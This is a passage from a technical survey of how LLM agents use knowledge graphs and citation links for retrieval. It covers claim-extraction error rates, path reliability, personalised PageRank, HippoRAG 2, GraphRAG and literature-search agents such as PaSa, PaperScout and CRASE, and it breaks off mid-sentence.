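The system treats claims from two papers as the same only if they match exactly. It uses a function called SHA-256 to convert the type of object, the rewritten statement and any parameters into a fixed-length code. Identical inputs give the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Each claim in a new paper joins an existing entry if the codes match and otherwise creates a new entry. The system never rewrites existing matches, so the computation needed to add a paper is proportional to that paper's own content.

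Exact matching prevents a claim about mice from merging with a similar claim about patients, but it also keeps "fish oil lowers blood viscosity" separate from "fish oil reduces blood viscosity". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases stay separate and are connected only by the similarity of their embeddings. An agent can therefore follow recorded links from a conclusion to its premises within a paper, but moving to another paper will often mean going to a nearby vector. The crucial step in the fish oil case is between papers, so an agent using the largest claim graph discussed here would make that step by vector retrieval, unless two papers worded a claim identically.

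In *AskChem* (2026), a claim graph for chemistry, an extractor proposes typed links between claims across papers, such as "supports", "extends" and "contradicts". The graph has 171,342 of these links, and one of the developers, an expert in the field, checked a sample of 148. The developers use the links to supplement text search.

Huang and colleagues audited 100 random papers containing 3,904 extracted objects. A language model compared each object with the full text, and experts reviewed all the flagged objects but no others. They confirmed that about 38 of the 3,904 objects (0.97%) were hallucinated. Most were errors of meaning, such as a correct number attached to the wrong thing, a miscount or a reversed direction. The rate is low, but it excludes any errors the model failed to flag. The audit also didn't measure how much of each paper was left out of the graph.

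If the same rate held for all 1.4 billion claims, almost 14 million of them would be hallucinated. A misreading made while building the graph is stored in it, whereas one made while answering a question affects only that answer. Every agent that later retrieves the stored claim gets it with a genuine citation attached, and will repeat the error even if it follows the links faithfully.

### How often extracted links are right

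In a stricter test from psychology, *EmpiriGraph-Psy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs drawn by language models with graphs drawn by three trained psychology students, showing the variables and relations in 210 abstracts. The best pipeline used GPT-5.4 for its first and last stages and GPT-5.2 for those between. It produced 1,658 links, of which 1,212 matched the students' 1,712, for a precision of 73% and a recall of 71%. Ignoring the type and direction of links added only 49 matches, so most of the unmatched links weren't simply mislabelled.

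The scoring paired the two sets of variables in whatever way produced the most matches, ignoring their names. In a sample of 100 pairs, 87 referred to the same variable, so the scores are probably a little too high. But F1 was only 0.72 to 0.83 when one student's graph was scored against another's, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings.

Dividing the work into stages mattered more than which of the better models was used. GPT-5.4 scored an average F1 of 0.53 with a single direct prompt and 0.69 with the full pipeline, and the combination with GPT-5.2 reached 0.74. Gemini 3 Flash found 78% of the links with 54% precision, while the older GPT-4o found 51% with 74% precision. All the models ran on low reasoning settings where available, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

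Other audits give much higher figures. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) describes an agent that builds a graph while it researches a question. Its developers checked 6,014 triples from 100 runs and found problems with 2.4%, including 0.65% that had no basis in the evidence and 0.27% with a distorted direction or meaning. Most of the other faulty triples were loosely related to the evidence but not stated in it.

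The audits measure whether the text supports each link the model recorded. Zhao and colleagues test whether the model recorded the links that trained readers would draw, with the right type and direction. An extractor can do well on an audit by recording the easy statements and leaving out the hard ones, so an error rate near 1% doesn't mean the graph represents 99% of the papers' findings.

### Right answers from wrong links

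*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) examines how these errors affect answers. Its system converts passages into a graph, and a language model writes a formal query for each question. A database runs the query, and the result is the answer. The answer can't depart from the recorded links because no model turns the result into prose and the system doesn't fall back on text search.

The database also returns a formula showing which links it used. Multiplication means the answer needs both links, and addition means either is enough. For example, $a \times b + c$ means the answer follows from links $a$ and $b$ together, or from $c$ alone. Each link points to the exact words it came from, so a reader can check the answer against the text.

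The researchers tried this on 400 multi-step questions from two benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Conditions were unusually favourable because the graphs came only from passages known to contain the evidence, and the model that built them was given the questions, the expected answers and the reasoning behind them. Even so, the system returned an answer to only 327 questions, and gave a complete trace to the text for 311 of them. On MuSiQue, it returned no answer to 66 of 200 questions.

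The system reached some correct answers through errors. It correctly returned India when asked which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* came from, but the word "Indian" in the cited passage described the film, and the extractor had attached it to the director. It also returned the right year, 1986, when asked when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* closed, but it had not checked that the company, Acornsoft, published the game. In a third case, the graph contained both a man's father and the father's birth date, but the system found no answer because the father appeared as two separate nodes.

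All 311 traces passed the automatic checks, which confirm that the quoted words exist at the recorded place but can't confirm that they support the link. El Amrani and Galárraga present these as representative cases and don't estimate how common each error is. The cases do show that a correct final answer is weak evidence for a correct path, and that someone still has to read the source even with complete traceability.

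### Errors and gaps along a path

Suppose that each link is right with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. The probability that every link on a path of $k$ links is right is

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ links right}) = p^k$$

The table applies this formula to the precision figures from the climate, web research and psychology studies.

| Extracted links | $p$ | 2 links | 5 links | 10 links |
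|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate papers, after filtering | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Web research graph | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Climate papers, before filtering | 0.941 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Psychology abstracts | 0.731 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The chance of an error grows with the length of a chain of explicit links, just as it does when an agent reads passages and writes its own notes, since the agent may misread a passage at each step. A graph has the advantage only if its links are more reliable than the agent's own reading, or if the agent checks each link against its source. The formula also measures only faithfulness to the text, so a link that accurately copies a false finding counts as correct.

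The independence assumption is wrong because errors cluster in badly written papers, and one bad merge corrupts every path through that node. Some paths are therefore much more reliable than $p^k$ suggests, and others much less. A search for discoveries probably selects the less reliable ones, because a wrong link or a bad merge can join two unrelated fields and create the kind of unexpected connection the search is meant to find.

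Missing links compound in a similar way. If a graph contains 71% of the true links, as in the psychology test, and links are missing at random, it contains a complete two-link path about half the time and a complete five-link path 18% of the time. When the path is incomplete, an agent confined to the graph has to abstain or find another path through it. El Amrani and Galárraga cite KAG, a system that answered from the part of the graph it retrieved in only 18 to 34% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and searched the text when the graph gave no result.

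An agent is more likely to find a connection if several routes lead to it. *Enriched knowledge representation in biological fields* (Pu, Beck and Verspoor, 2025) summarises Swanson's argument with three intermediate effects: lower blood viscosity, less platelet clumping and changes in how blood vessels react. If each two-link route has an independent 50% chance of being in the graph, the chance that at least one is there is 88%. Adding more links would raise this chance, but it would also create more false routes for the agent to reject.

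### Lost conditions and contradictory findings

A path can mislead even if $p = 1$, because a triple often omits the conditions under which its relation holds. Pu and colleagues analysed 56 abstracts on Alzheimer's disease and found that plain links between pairs of entities could fully represent only 20% of the discoveries. Another 73% also needed nested links, which attach a condition or method to a whole finding. The remaining 7% also needed links that join more than two entities, for example to represent a blood test that combines three markers.

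One abstract reported that the antibody semorinemab reduced tau pathology, a protein abnormality associated with Alzheimer's, in mice. It reported only that the antibody engaged its target, the tau protein, in patients. A simple graph can link "tau pathology" to "mice", but that link doesn't record that the drug's effect was seen in mice. An agent could follow "semorinemab, reduces, tau pathology" and then "tau pathology, occurs in, Alzheimer's disease", and conclude that the drug reduces the pathology in patients. Each link would be faithful to a paper, but the conclusion would go beyond the evidence. A triple can also omit the dose. If fish oil lowers viscosity at twelve capsules a day, "fish oil, lowers, viscosity" doesn't show that the finding may not apply to someone who takes one.

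The extractor in *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) stores a list of conditions with each relation, such as "in the liver" or "during pregnancy". The settings in the Large Knowledge Model serve a similar purpose. But conditions are hard to extract. In the psychology test, the best pipeline found only 60% of the links that record how a third variable changes a relation. It mislabelled about 15% of these links, most often as a simple effect of one variable on another.

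Lost conditions also create false contradictions. The Albany trial could produce both "fish oil, relieves, Raynaud's" and "fish oil, does not relieve, Raynaud's", because its results differed between the primary and secondary forms of the disease. *Towards a characterization of apparent contradictions in the biomedical literature* (Rosemblat, Fiszman and colleagues, 2019) looked for differences between studies that might explain such conflicts. In *BioDivergence* (2026), a language model labelled 100 pairs of biomedical claims and found 37 contradictions that depended on context and only one direct contradiction. A simpler rule-based method found three and none, so the numbers depend heavily on the labeller. Human reviewers in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) confirmed one of 16 candidate contradictions, in which two instruments had measured the same object and disagreed.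 The paper warns that a graph which records "adds limiting conditions" as "negates" will accumulate false conflicts as it grows.

How a system handles conflicts therefore matters. *A Tale of Two Graphs* corrects or deletes a link when new evidence contradicts it, which makes sense if the link was an extraction error. *Decoding Plastic Toxicity* (2025) resolves conflicts by confidence score and the credibility of the source, for example when one abstract reports that microplastics contribute to Crohn's disease and another reports that they do not. That rule could not settle the fish oil conflict, because both statements come from the same trial and each is correct for the patients it describes.

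## How an agent moves through a graph

Even if a graph records every link in Swanson's argument correctly, the agent still has to find a useful starting node and then pick the right links out of hundreds. In some systems, a program follows a fixed rule that is the same for every question, while in others a language model chooses which of the available links to follow next.

### Finding a starting node

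A program first has to match the question to one or more nodes, usually by vector retrieval. *PersonalAI 2.0* (Menschikov, Iskornev and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to pick out the names in the question. It then looks for nodes with similar embeddings or matching words, and keeps several candidates for each name in case the closest one is wrong. *GAAMA* (2026) instead embeds the whole question, takes the nearest nodes, and follows their links to collect nodes that the vector search missed.

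Most graph retrieval therefore combines text search with following links. For the question "Could anything in the diet help a patient with Raynaud's?", text search easily finds the nodes "Raynaud's" and "diet" because both words appear in the question. Links can help the agent find "blood viscosity", which the question doesn't mention. This method fails when the question and the graph use different names for the same thing, or when a name is ambiguous. For example, an agent that starts from "EPA" meaning the Environmental Protection Agency, rather than the fatty acid, can follow every later link correctly and still not reach fish oil.

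### Expanding the neighbourhood

The simplest rule is for the agent to collect every node within a set number of links of its starting point. If each node has $b$ neighbours and no two neighbourhoods overlap, hop $h$ adds $b(b-1)^{h-1}$ new nodes. With 20 neighbours each, the first hop adds 20 nodes, the second 380 and the third 7,220. Real graphs can be much denser. Wren's network averaged nearly 200 links per term, which helps explain why most of its terms lay within two hops of most others.

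Programs therefore tend to stop after a hop or two and rank what they have collected. In *RLM-on-KG*, Volpini and Raad (2026) test a version that takes less than a second. It retrieves the eight passages closest to the question, picks out their main entities, fetches other passages that mention those entities, and keeps the 20 passages closest to the question. Their graph records only which passage mentions which entity, so one expansion can go from a passage on Raynaud's to a passage on fish oil because both mention "blood viscosity".

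A program that finds the fish oil paper through links may well discard it when it then sorts the results by similarity to the original question. In the toy index, the paper ranked below a study of office workers' diets.

### Personalised PageRank

A program can also score nodes by how easily a random walk reaches them. Ordinary PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, imagines a walker who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to any node in the graph. In personalised PageRank the jumps always lead back to the starting nodes, so nodes near them score higher. The scores satisfy

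$$\pi = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)W^{\top}\pi$$

The vector $\pi$ holds each node's score, which is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. The vector $p$ holds the starting weights, which add up to 1. $W_{ij}$ is the probability of stepping from node $i$ to a linked node $j$, which is one divided by the number of links at $i$ if all links count equally. Multiplying by the transpose $W^{\top}$ adds up the probability arriving at each node. At each step, the walker jumps back to a starting node with probability $\alpha$. *Aethel* (2026), which applies the method to financial documents, uses $\alpha = 0.15$ and splits the starting weight equally among the entities it finds in the question.

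Take a graph of four nodes in a row: Raynaud's, blood viscosity, fish oil and diet. The question names the first and the last, so each gets half the starting weight:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad p = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0 \\ 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let $\alpha = 0.2$, and begin with $\pi = p$. In the first round, viscosity receives everything that leaves Raynaud's, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and fish oil receives the same from diet. The two starting nodes get 0.1 each from the jumps back. After the second round, Raynaud's and diet have 0.26 each, and viscosity and fish oil have 0.24 each. The scores swing less each round until they settle at the values in the third column below. The second column shows the scores when starting from Raynaud's alone, and the last shows them after adding a fifth node,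 "patients", linked to the other four.

| Node | Start at Raynaud's | Start at Raynaud's and diet | Same two starts, "patients" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raynaud's | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Blood viscosity | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Fish oil | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Diet | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Patients | | | 0.25 |

When the search starts from two nodes, the nodes between them receive score from both sides, and fish oil ties for first. This is the best argument for the method, since nobody had to specify that viscosity mattered. The method works less well if the question names only Raynaud's. Fish oil then ranks third of four, and in a real graph many direct neighbours of Raynaud's would probably outrank it.

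### Heavily connected nodes

The last column shows a more general problem. "Patients" doesn't help answer the question, but it ranks first because every other node leads to it, while fish oil drops from joint first to joint last. *Breaking the Static Graph* (2026) describes the same effect in question answering, where random walks drift towards generic entities such as "United States" or "Song" and away from those that connect two facts.

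Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Connectivity Misleads*, measured how much links alone can raise a document's rank. They linked 100,195 web documents by shared entities. For each question, they chose an irrelevant document ranked between 11th and 100th and added random links from it to other irrelevant documents, leaving its text unchanged. Under personalised PageRank, the chosen documents rose from an average rank of 51 to 25 and entered the top ten in 15% of trials.

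Their remedy scores a document $v$ by

$$S(v) = \frac{M(v)}{\sqrt{b(v)}}$$

$M(v)$ is the strength of the single best path from a starting node to $v$. It equals the starting weight times the probability of each step, with a discount for every link. The denominator uses $b(v)$, the share of visits that $v$ would get from a walker who restarts anywhere in the graph. In the five-node example, the nodes "patients", "viscosity" and "fish oil" are each one link from a starting node, and their best paths are equally strong. But $b$ is 0.27 for "patients" and 0.21 for the other two, which now rank ahead of it.

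On the real graph, the best-connected tenth of documents filled 57% of the top ten places under personalised PageRank and 34% under the corrected score. The corrected score also found more of the needed documents in its first ten results, 26.5% compared with 21.9% for plain personalised PageRank and 20.8% for vector search. In lists of 1,000, plain personalised PageRank found fewer of them than vector search, and the corrected score found slightly more.

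*MemGraphRAG* (2026) uses a cruder fix, dividing the starting weight of an entity type by the logarithm of its number of links. Any such penalty risks down-weighting a useful bridge that is also heavily connected, as "blood viscosity" would be in a graph of blood research.

### HippoRAG 2

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, built a retrieval system called HippoRAG 2 around personalised PageRank. A language model first extracts triples from every passage. Their subjects and objects become phrase nodes, and each passage becomes a node with links to the phrases it contains. The program also adds a synonym link between any two phrases with sufficiently similar embeddings. It then handles a question in four steps:

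1. The program embeds the whole question and retrieves the five triples closest to it.
2. A language model discards the triples that look irrelevant.
3. Up to five phrases from the remaining triples become starting nodes. Every passage becomes one too, weighted by its similarity to the question times 0.05.
4. The program runs personalised PageRank and returns the passages with the highest scores.

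One test question is which county the footballer Erik Hort's birthplace is in. Vector retrieval finds the passage on Hort, followed by passages on a park in Minnesota and on Hertfordshire. HippoRAG 2 retrieves a triple that gives Montebello as the birthplace, starts a walk through the graph there, and returns the passage on Montebello in third place. That passage contains the answer, Rockland County.

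Moving through the graph depends more on vectors than the term "knowledge graph" suggests. The graph for the MuSiQue questions had about 1.4 million links, of which about 80% were synonym links and only 10% were relations extracted from text. So most of the links connect phrases with similar embeddings, much like the links that speed up nearest-neighbour search in a vector index.

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues also show how much retrieval depends on where the search starts in the graph. They averaged results over three sets of multi-step questions, with the filter switched off. Matching the question to whole triples found 86.4% of the needed passages in the first five results, compared with 74.6% when starting from names in the question and 59.6% when matching the question to single nodes.

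They then examined 100 questions for which the system had missed at least one passage. In 26, no starting phrase came from the right documents after filtering, compared with 7 before. The filter prunes early, removing facts before the walk can show what they lead to. For example, the fact that patients with Raynaud's have thick blood could easily look irrelevant to a question about diet. The filter still helped slightly overall, raising average recall from 86.4% to 87.1%. In half of the 100 questions, at least half of the starting phrases came from the right documents, but the walk still ranked the passages badly. Gaps in the graph seemed to matter less, since only two questions had no phrase from the right passages within one link of the starting nodes.

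### Summaries for overview questions

Some questions, such as "What are the main themes in these papers?", have no sensible starting node. They concern the whole collection, so no small set of passages can answer them. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's GraphRAG, which is designed for such questions.

A language model extracts entities, relations and claims from each chunk of text and writes short descriptions of them. The Leiden algorithm divides the resulting graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves, and divides these into smaller communities until it can't split them further. The model then summarizes each community, starting with the smallest. When the full descriptions for a larger community don't fit in the model's context window, it uses summaries of the smaller communities inside it.

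To answer a question, the program shuffles the summaries from one level and splits them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program discards answers rated 0, and the model combines the most helpful of the rest into a final answer. In tests on collections of about a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), a language model judged GraphRAG's answers to be more comprehensive and more varied than those from vector retrieval. Those criteria measure breadth, so a high score doesn't mean that the individual facts are right.

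This procedure uses links only to form the communities and doesn't follow a path when it answers. If Raynaud's and fish oil fell into different communities, one summary might mention thick blood and another thinner blood, but only if the model included these details. The model would then have to connect them while combining partial answers. GraphRAG also has a local mode, which expands from entities near the question, and Volpini and Raad based their one-hop rule on it.

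### Letting the model choose

A language model can also choose each link itself. In *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval*, Polonuer, Vittor and colleagues (2026) give an agent two tools. One searches the descriptions of all nodes by keyword, for breadth, and the other lists the neighbours of one node, for depth. The agent can restrict the neighbours to certain types of node or link and rank them against a short query. It adds useful nodes to a list and decides when to switch tools and when to stop.

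To answer the question about Raynaud's, the agent could search for the disease, list its links to properties of the blood, pick viscosity, and then list only the foods and supplements connected to it. Filtering by type removes "patients" without a penalty for highly connected nodes, provided the graph stores types and the agent picks the right one.

Polonuer and colleagues tested the method on STaRK, a benchmark with three graphs, using GPT-4.1 and a vote among three parallel runs. The first result was correct for 73.4% of questions on a graph of scholarly papers, 48.2% on a biomedical graph and 55.8% on a graph of Amazon products. A strong embedding model scored 37.9%, 15.6% and 42.1%. On a tenth of the questions, removing the neighbour tool lowered the score from 79.2% to 30.5% on the scholarly graph and from 49.2% to 23.1% on the biomedical one. The score fell only from 58.5% to 54.5%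 on the product graph, where most questions depend on descriptions.

This result is some evidence that a capable agent needs a graph, since the agent without the neighbour tool could still search repeatedly. The evidence is limited because that agent could search only the descriptions of nodes. It may have been unable to find facts that the graph stores only as links, such as who wrote a paper, whereas an agent reading the papers themselves would see the names at the top. The benchmark also expects every answer to be a node in the graph, which suits a method that moves from node to node.

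In many failed runs on the scholarly and biomedical graphs, the agent never listed a node's neighbours, apparently because it didn't recognise that the question required it. In other failed runs, it listed neighbours again and again without converging. In successful runs, it rarely listed them more than ten times.

Being able to start a new search also seems to matter. Think-on-Graph, an earlier agent that extends a few promising paths from its starting nodes, averaged 20% across the three graphs with GPT-4o, compared with 59% for the newer method with GPT-4.1. Keeping only a few paths is another form of early pruning, and an agent that can't start a new search can't easily return to the paths it dropped. Menschikov and colleagues let the model revise the rest of its search plan after each step and start the next step anywhere in the graph. With a small model of seven billion parameters,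 plan revision raised the share of answers that a language model judged correct by an average of 18 percentage points across five question sets.

These freedoms improve retrieval but weaken the main argument for links. If links reduce hallucination by limiting what the agent can assert next, that limit largely disappears when the agent can jump to any node. It can then claim that two nodes are related because it visited both, even if no path connects them.

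In Li and colleagues' system, links guide the agent more than they restrict it. The agent gets a map of the top documents, with short previews and the shared entities that connect them, and it can also read and search the full texts. With GPT-6-Luna as the model, it answered 91.1% of 830 hard research questions, compared with 88.9% for the best competing agent, which ranks passages by relevance without a graph. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gain in accuracy was smaller (95.3% compared with 93.9%), but the graph agent made fewer than half as many tool calls per question, 18 compared with 39.

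In a smaller test on 100 questions, accuracy fell from 93% to 83% when the researchers either replaced the map with a plain list or removed the tool for exploring around a chosen document. Over all 830 questions, that tool fetched 67 new relevant documents and displayed 372 that earlier searches had collected but not shown.

### When the model's choices repay their cost

Volpini and Raad compared fixed rules with a model's own choices for moving through the same graph. They used 519 questions about five novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The fixed multi-hop rule visited all neighbours in order, up to three hops out, and stopped when it had enough passages. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose among nine tools for searching, listing neighbours and reading. The scores measure only how well each method found the relevant passages, not the quality of any answers.

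| Method | Tokens per question | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | about 2,000 | 27.6% | 72.0% | 38.4% |
| One-hop expansion | about 2,000 | 41.5% | 55.6% | 45.4% |
| Fixed multi-hop rule | about 5,000 | 39.6% | 53.0% | 43.3% |
| Model's choice | about 50,000 | 41.9% | 56.0% | 45.8% |

The model beat the fixed multi-hop rule by 2.5 points of F1, a statistically significant gain, but used ten times as many tokens. One-hop expansion did practically as well as the model with about 2,000 tokens and in under a second, while the model took two to five minutes. Plain vector search found the largest share of the relevant passages, and the graph methods scored higher on F1 because they returned less irrelevant material. Volpini and Raad take the results as proof that scattered evidence requires graph navigation, but the recall scores don't support this.

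The agent made better choices with a better model. In a separate run with Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost roughly seven cents per question, the agent's F1 was 47.2%, compared with 44.8% for one-hop expansion and 42.8% for the fixed multi-hop rule. With Gemma 4 E2B, a small model running locally, the agent did no better than the fixed rule and failed to finish 53 of 100 questions. Today's best models are far stronger than any of these, so the benefit may now be larger.

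Two questions show how using extra tokens can help or hurt. In one, the relevant evidence was spread over 13 passages. The fixed rule stopped after two hops with an F1 of 0.35, while the model followed characters' associates and shared locations for 12 hops and reached 0.61. In the other, the evidence was close to the starting nodes. The fixed rule scored 0.80, while the model visited 54 entities and scored 0.40. On average, Gemini's advantage over the fixed rule was 1.9 points when the evidence was in five passages or fewer, 3.2 points for six to ten, and 2.4 points for more than ten. This gives some support for using more tokens when evidence is scattered, though the advantage doesn't keep growing with the number of passages.

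The study used the same embedding model to label passages as relevant and to rank the results. This weakness affects all the scores and probably favours passages that vector search can find. On 50 MuSiQue questions, each with a graph of only about 20 passages, the model-guided searches also trailed one-hop expansion by about three points. Volpini and Raad suggest first trying the method that takes less compute and using the model only when the evidence looks scattered. This seems sensible, but a system would need to judge whether the evidence was scattered before finding it.

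### Choosing between the web, vectors and the graph

An agent for literature search may also have to decide which source to consult. Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-K1*, built a graph from 2.46 million scientific papers and gave agents three ways to find evidence. A web search finds recent papers. A second search uses embeddings and keywords to find summaries of individual paragraphs, figures, tables and equations. The third follows typed links between papers, methods and datasets.

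A language model first assigns each question to one of five categories, and the category determines the weight of each of the three sources. A result's final score is the weighted sum of its scores from those sources, with zero for any source that didn't return it.

| Type of question | Web | Passages, figures and tables | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Recent work | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
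| Figures, tables or equations | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| History of an idea, or comparison | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Suppose only the web search finds a new trial of fish oil, with a score of 0.9. The trial gets 0.63 if the model classifies the question as being about recent work, but only 0.18 if it classifies it as being about the history of an idea. Misclassifying the question can therefore rank the right paper too low before the agent has followed any links.

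One link tool lists the papers citing a given paper, and another finds the shortest path between two concepts. A shortest-path tool could check Swanson's idea quickly, but the agent would have to supply both "Raynaud's" and "fish oil", and identifying fish oil was the discovery. The tool might also return a path through "patients" instead of viscosity, since both are equally short. The tools find their starting nodes by matching names, so the agent has to think of synonyms itself. When several nodes share a name, the tools use the number of links to choose between them.

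Cao and colleagues tested Agents-K1 on FrontierScience-Research, a set of research-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. With it, GPT-5.2's score rose from 25.2% to 39.4%, and Gemini-3's rose from 7.9% to 24.6%. On geoscience research questions, Gemini-3's share of correct answers rose from 61.0% to 71.5%. In both tests, the models without Agents-K1 answered from memory, and for FrontierScience-Research the researchers built the graph from papers they had looked up for the benchmark's questions. Much of the improvement could therefore come from having relevant papers at all, rather than from the links or the routing.

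## Citation links and semantic search compared at finding papers

Literature search is a cleaner test of links than question answering is, because the score depends only on which papers a system returns. The links are mostly citations, so extraction errors matter less. An agent with a citation tool can start from a paper it has already found, called a seed, and list that paper's references or the later papers that cite it. This step is called citation expansion.

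### PaSa and PaSaMaster

PaSa (He et al., 2025) is an agent that many later systems use as a baseline. *WisPaper* (2025) describes PaSa as calling search tools, reading the papers they return and following citations to find more.

Du, Jin and colleagues (2026) present PaSaMaster as a step beyond PaSa in *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval*. They object that agents like PaSa interpret the request at the start and don't revise that interpretation. In PaSaMaster, a strong language model turns the request into a checklist and a search plan. Cheaper models then retrieve papers and score them against the checklist, and the strong model uses the ranked results to revise the plan for the next round. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (2025), which describes the platform PaSaMaster runs on, mentions that it finds candidates through both citation networks and semantic similarity.

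Du and colleagues tested it on 244 expert-written requests in 38 disciplines. One request was for empirical studies of federated learning (training a model across several hospitals without pooling their data) on medical images, published in any of three named journals between 2023 and October 2025. A paper counts as correct only if it meets every condition. The last column of the table gives the share of returned papers that don't exist or have provably wrong details, such as a false author or date.

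| System | Recall@20 | F1@20 | Fabricated or misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0% |
| OpenScholar (semantic search) | 11.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with web tools | 25.3% | 16.7% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5 with web tools | 29.0% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Google Scholar Labs | 29.0% | 18.9% | 0% |
| PaSaMaster | 33.2% | 23.0% | 0% |

PaSaMaster came first and cost about five cents per request, compared with six dollars for GPT-5.2. It is unclear how much of this is due to citations, because Du and colleagues report no run without citation expansion, and PaSa was not in the comparison.

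The last column is more informative about hallucination. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 could search the web and open pages, but they wrote the final list of papers themselves and got some of it wrong. The other four systems return records from an index, and none of them fabricated a paper. These four include a keyword search and a semantic search, so avoiding fabrication doesn't depend on following links.

### Search and expansion on the same database

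*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared plain search with three agents that can follow citations, namely PaSa and the agents from *SPAR* (2025) and *PaperScout* (2026). All were run on the same large database of preprints, using 1,111 computer science requests that each had between 5 and 200 correct papers. SPAR's agent needs no special training and explores chains of references. PaperScout's agent, built by several of the *ScholarQuest* researchers, decides at each step whether to search again or expand a paper, based on its past actions and the papers found so far.

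| Method | Recall@25 | Recall@100 | Recall of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 10.3% | 20.6% | 29.3% |
| Vector and keyword search | 10.6% | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| SPAR | 19.7% | 26.9% | 29.0% |
| PaSa | 20.2% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| PaperScout | 21.4% | 31.2% | 35.2% |

The agents found about twice as many of the correct papers in their first 25 results as a single vector search did. But over the full lists, the vector search did about as well as SPAR and nearly as well as PaSa. The last column is only a rough comparison because the lists differ in length, but it suggests that much of the agents' advantage comes from judging candidates and ranking the good ones higher, which doesn't require citation links. Even PaperScout missed almost two thirds of the correct papers.

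Pan and colleagues also trace one request call by call. It asks for papers that use deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to summarise videos, and it has 11 correct answers. PaperScout's first four calls were keyword searches and found nine of them. Its sixth call expanded one of those nine and found the tenth, *DeepQAMVS*. Its twentieth call expanded a different paper and found the last, *Video Storytelling: Textual Summaries for Events*. That title mentions neither reinforcement learning nor video summarisation, so a keyword search could easily miss it.

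This example shows what citations can add, but the other two agents' runs make it less impressive. SPAR found eight of the 11 papers, six of them by expansion, and PaSa found seven, two by expansion. SPAR found *DeepQAMVS* with an ordinary search, which leaves *Video Storytelling* as the only paper that no agent found by searching. SPAR and PaSa also missed two papers that PaperScout had found with the plain query "reinforcement learning AND video summarization", so better queries would have helped them more than better use of citations.

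A second experiment gave seven language models the same two tools, one for searching and one for expanding citations, and 100 of the requests.

| Model | Calls per request | Share that expanded citations | Recall@50 | Recall of the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64 | 49% | 33.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 45% | 29.6% | 41.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49 | 64% | 24.9% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39 | 76% | 21.6% | 36.1% |
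| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 61 | 30% | 23.9% | 35.7% |
| PaperScout-4B | 46 | 44% | 20.4% | 29.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51 | 24% | 21.5% | 28.0% |

The two best models divided their calls almost evenly between the tools, but so did PaperScout-4B, which came second to last. GPT-5.6-Sol stood out for its many short queries, which averaged three words to Gemini's five. Each search turned up 17 new candidates, compared with Gemini's 7. Its prompt was designed for keyword search, which may explain some of this. Most of GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini came from papers ranked below 50th, which a human reader might never look at.

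All the agents struggled with requests that exclude something. GPT-5.6-Sol found 82% of the correct papers when the request named a setting, such as a dataset or an application, but only 41% when it set limits on the topic. When asked for papers on remote but not local data replication, PaSa, SPAR and PaperScout found none of the eight correct papers. Pan and colleagues suggest that agents treat the excluded term as a search term, and that expansion then leads them further into the wrong topic. Citations link related papers, so they don't help an agent that needs to avoid related papers.

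The answer lists probably favour the citation-following agents a little. Pan and colleagues built the lists by searching several engines, expanding the best results by up to two citation hops, and having language models judge the candidates. Human experts agreed with the models on 86% of a sample of 150 accepted papers. Because the models judged each paper on its title and abstract, being well cited was not enough to get onto a list. But a relevant paper that neither the searches nor the citations reached is missing from the lists, so no method gets credit for finding it.

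### CRASE

PaSa and PaperScout let a model decide when to expand. CRASE, a system that Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally-bounded Agentic Graph Exploration for Evidence-Grounded Scholarly DeepSearch*, describe, fixes the procedure in advance:

1. A language model splits the request into several short queries. The program runs each one once on Semantic Scholar and keeps up to ten seed papers that rank high for both relevance and recency.
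2. The program adds every paper that a seed cites or that cites a seed, along with all the citations among these papers.
3. A language model reduces each paper to four or five main claims. A second, smaller model estimates whether the claims of a cited paper support those of the paper citing it. The program removes links with little support.
4. A random walk that keeps returning to the seeds (personalised PageRank) ranks the papers that remain, and the program returns the top 50.

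The third step adds information that a bare citation lacks. For a paper $u$ that cites a paper $v$, CRASE computes

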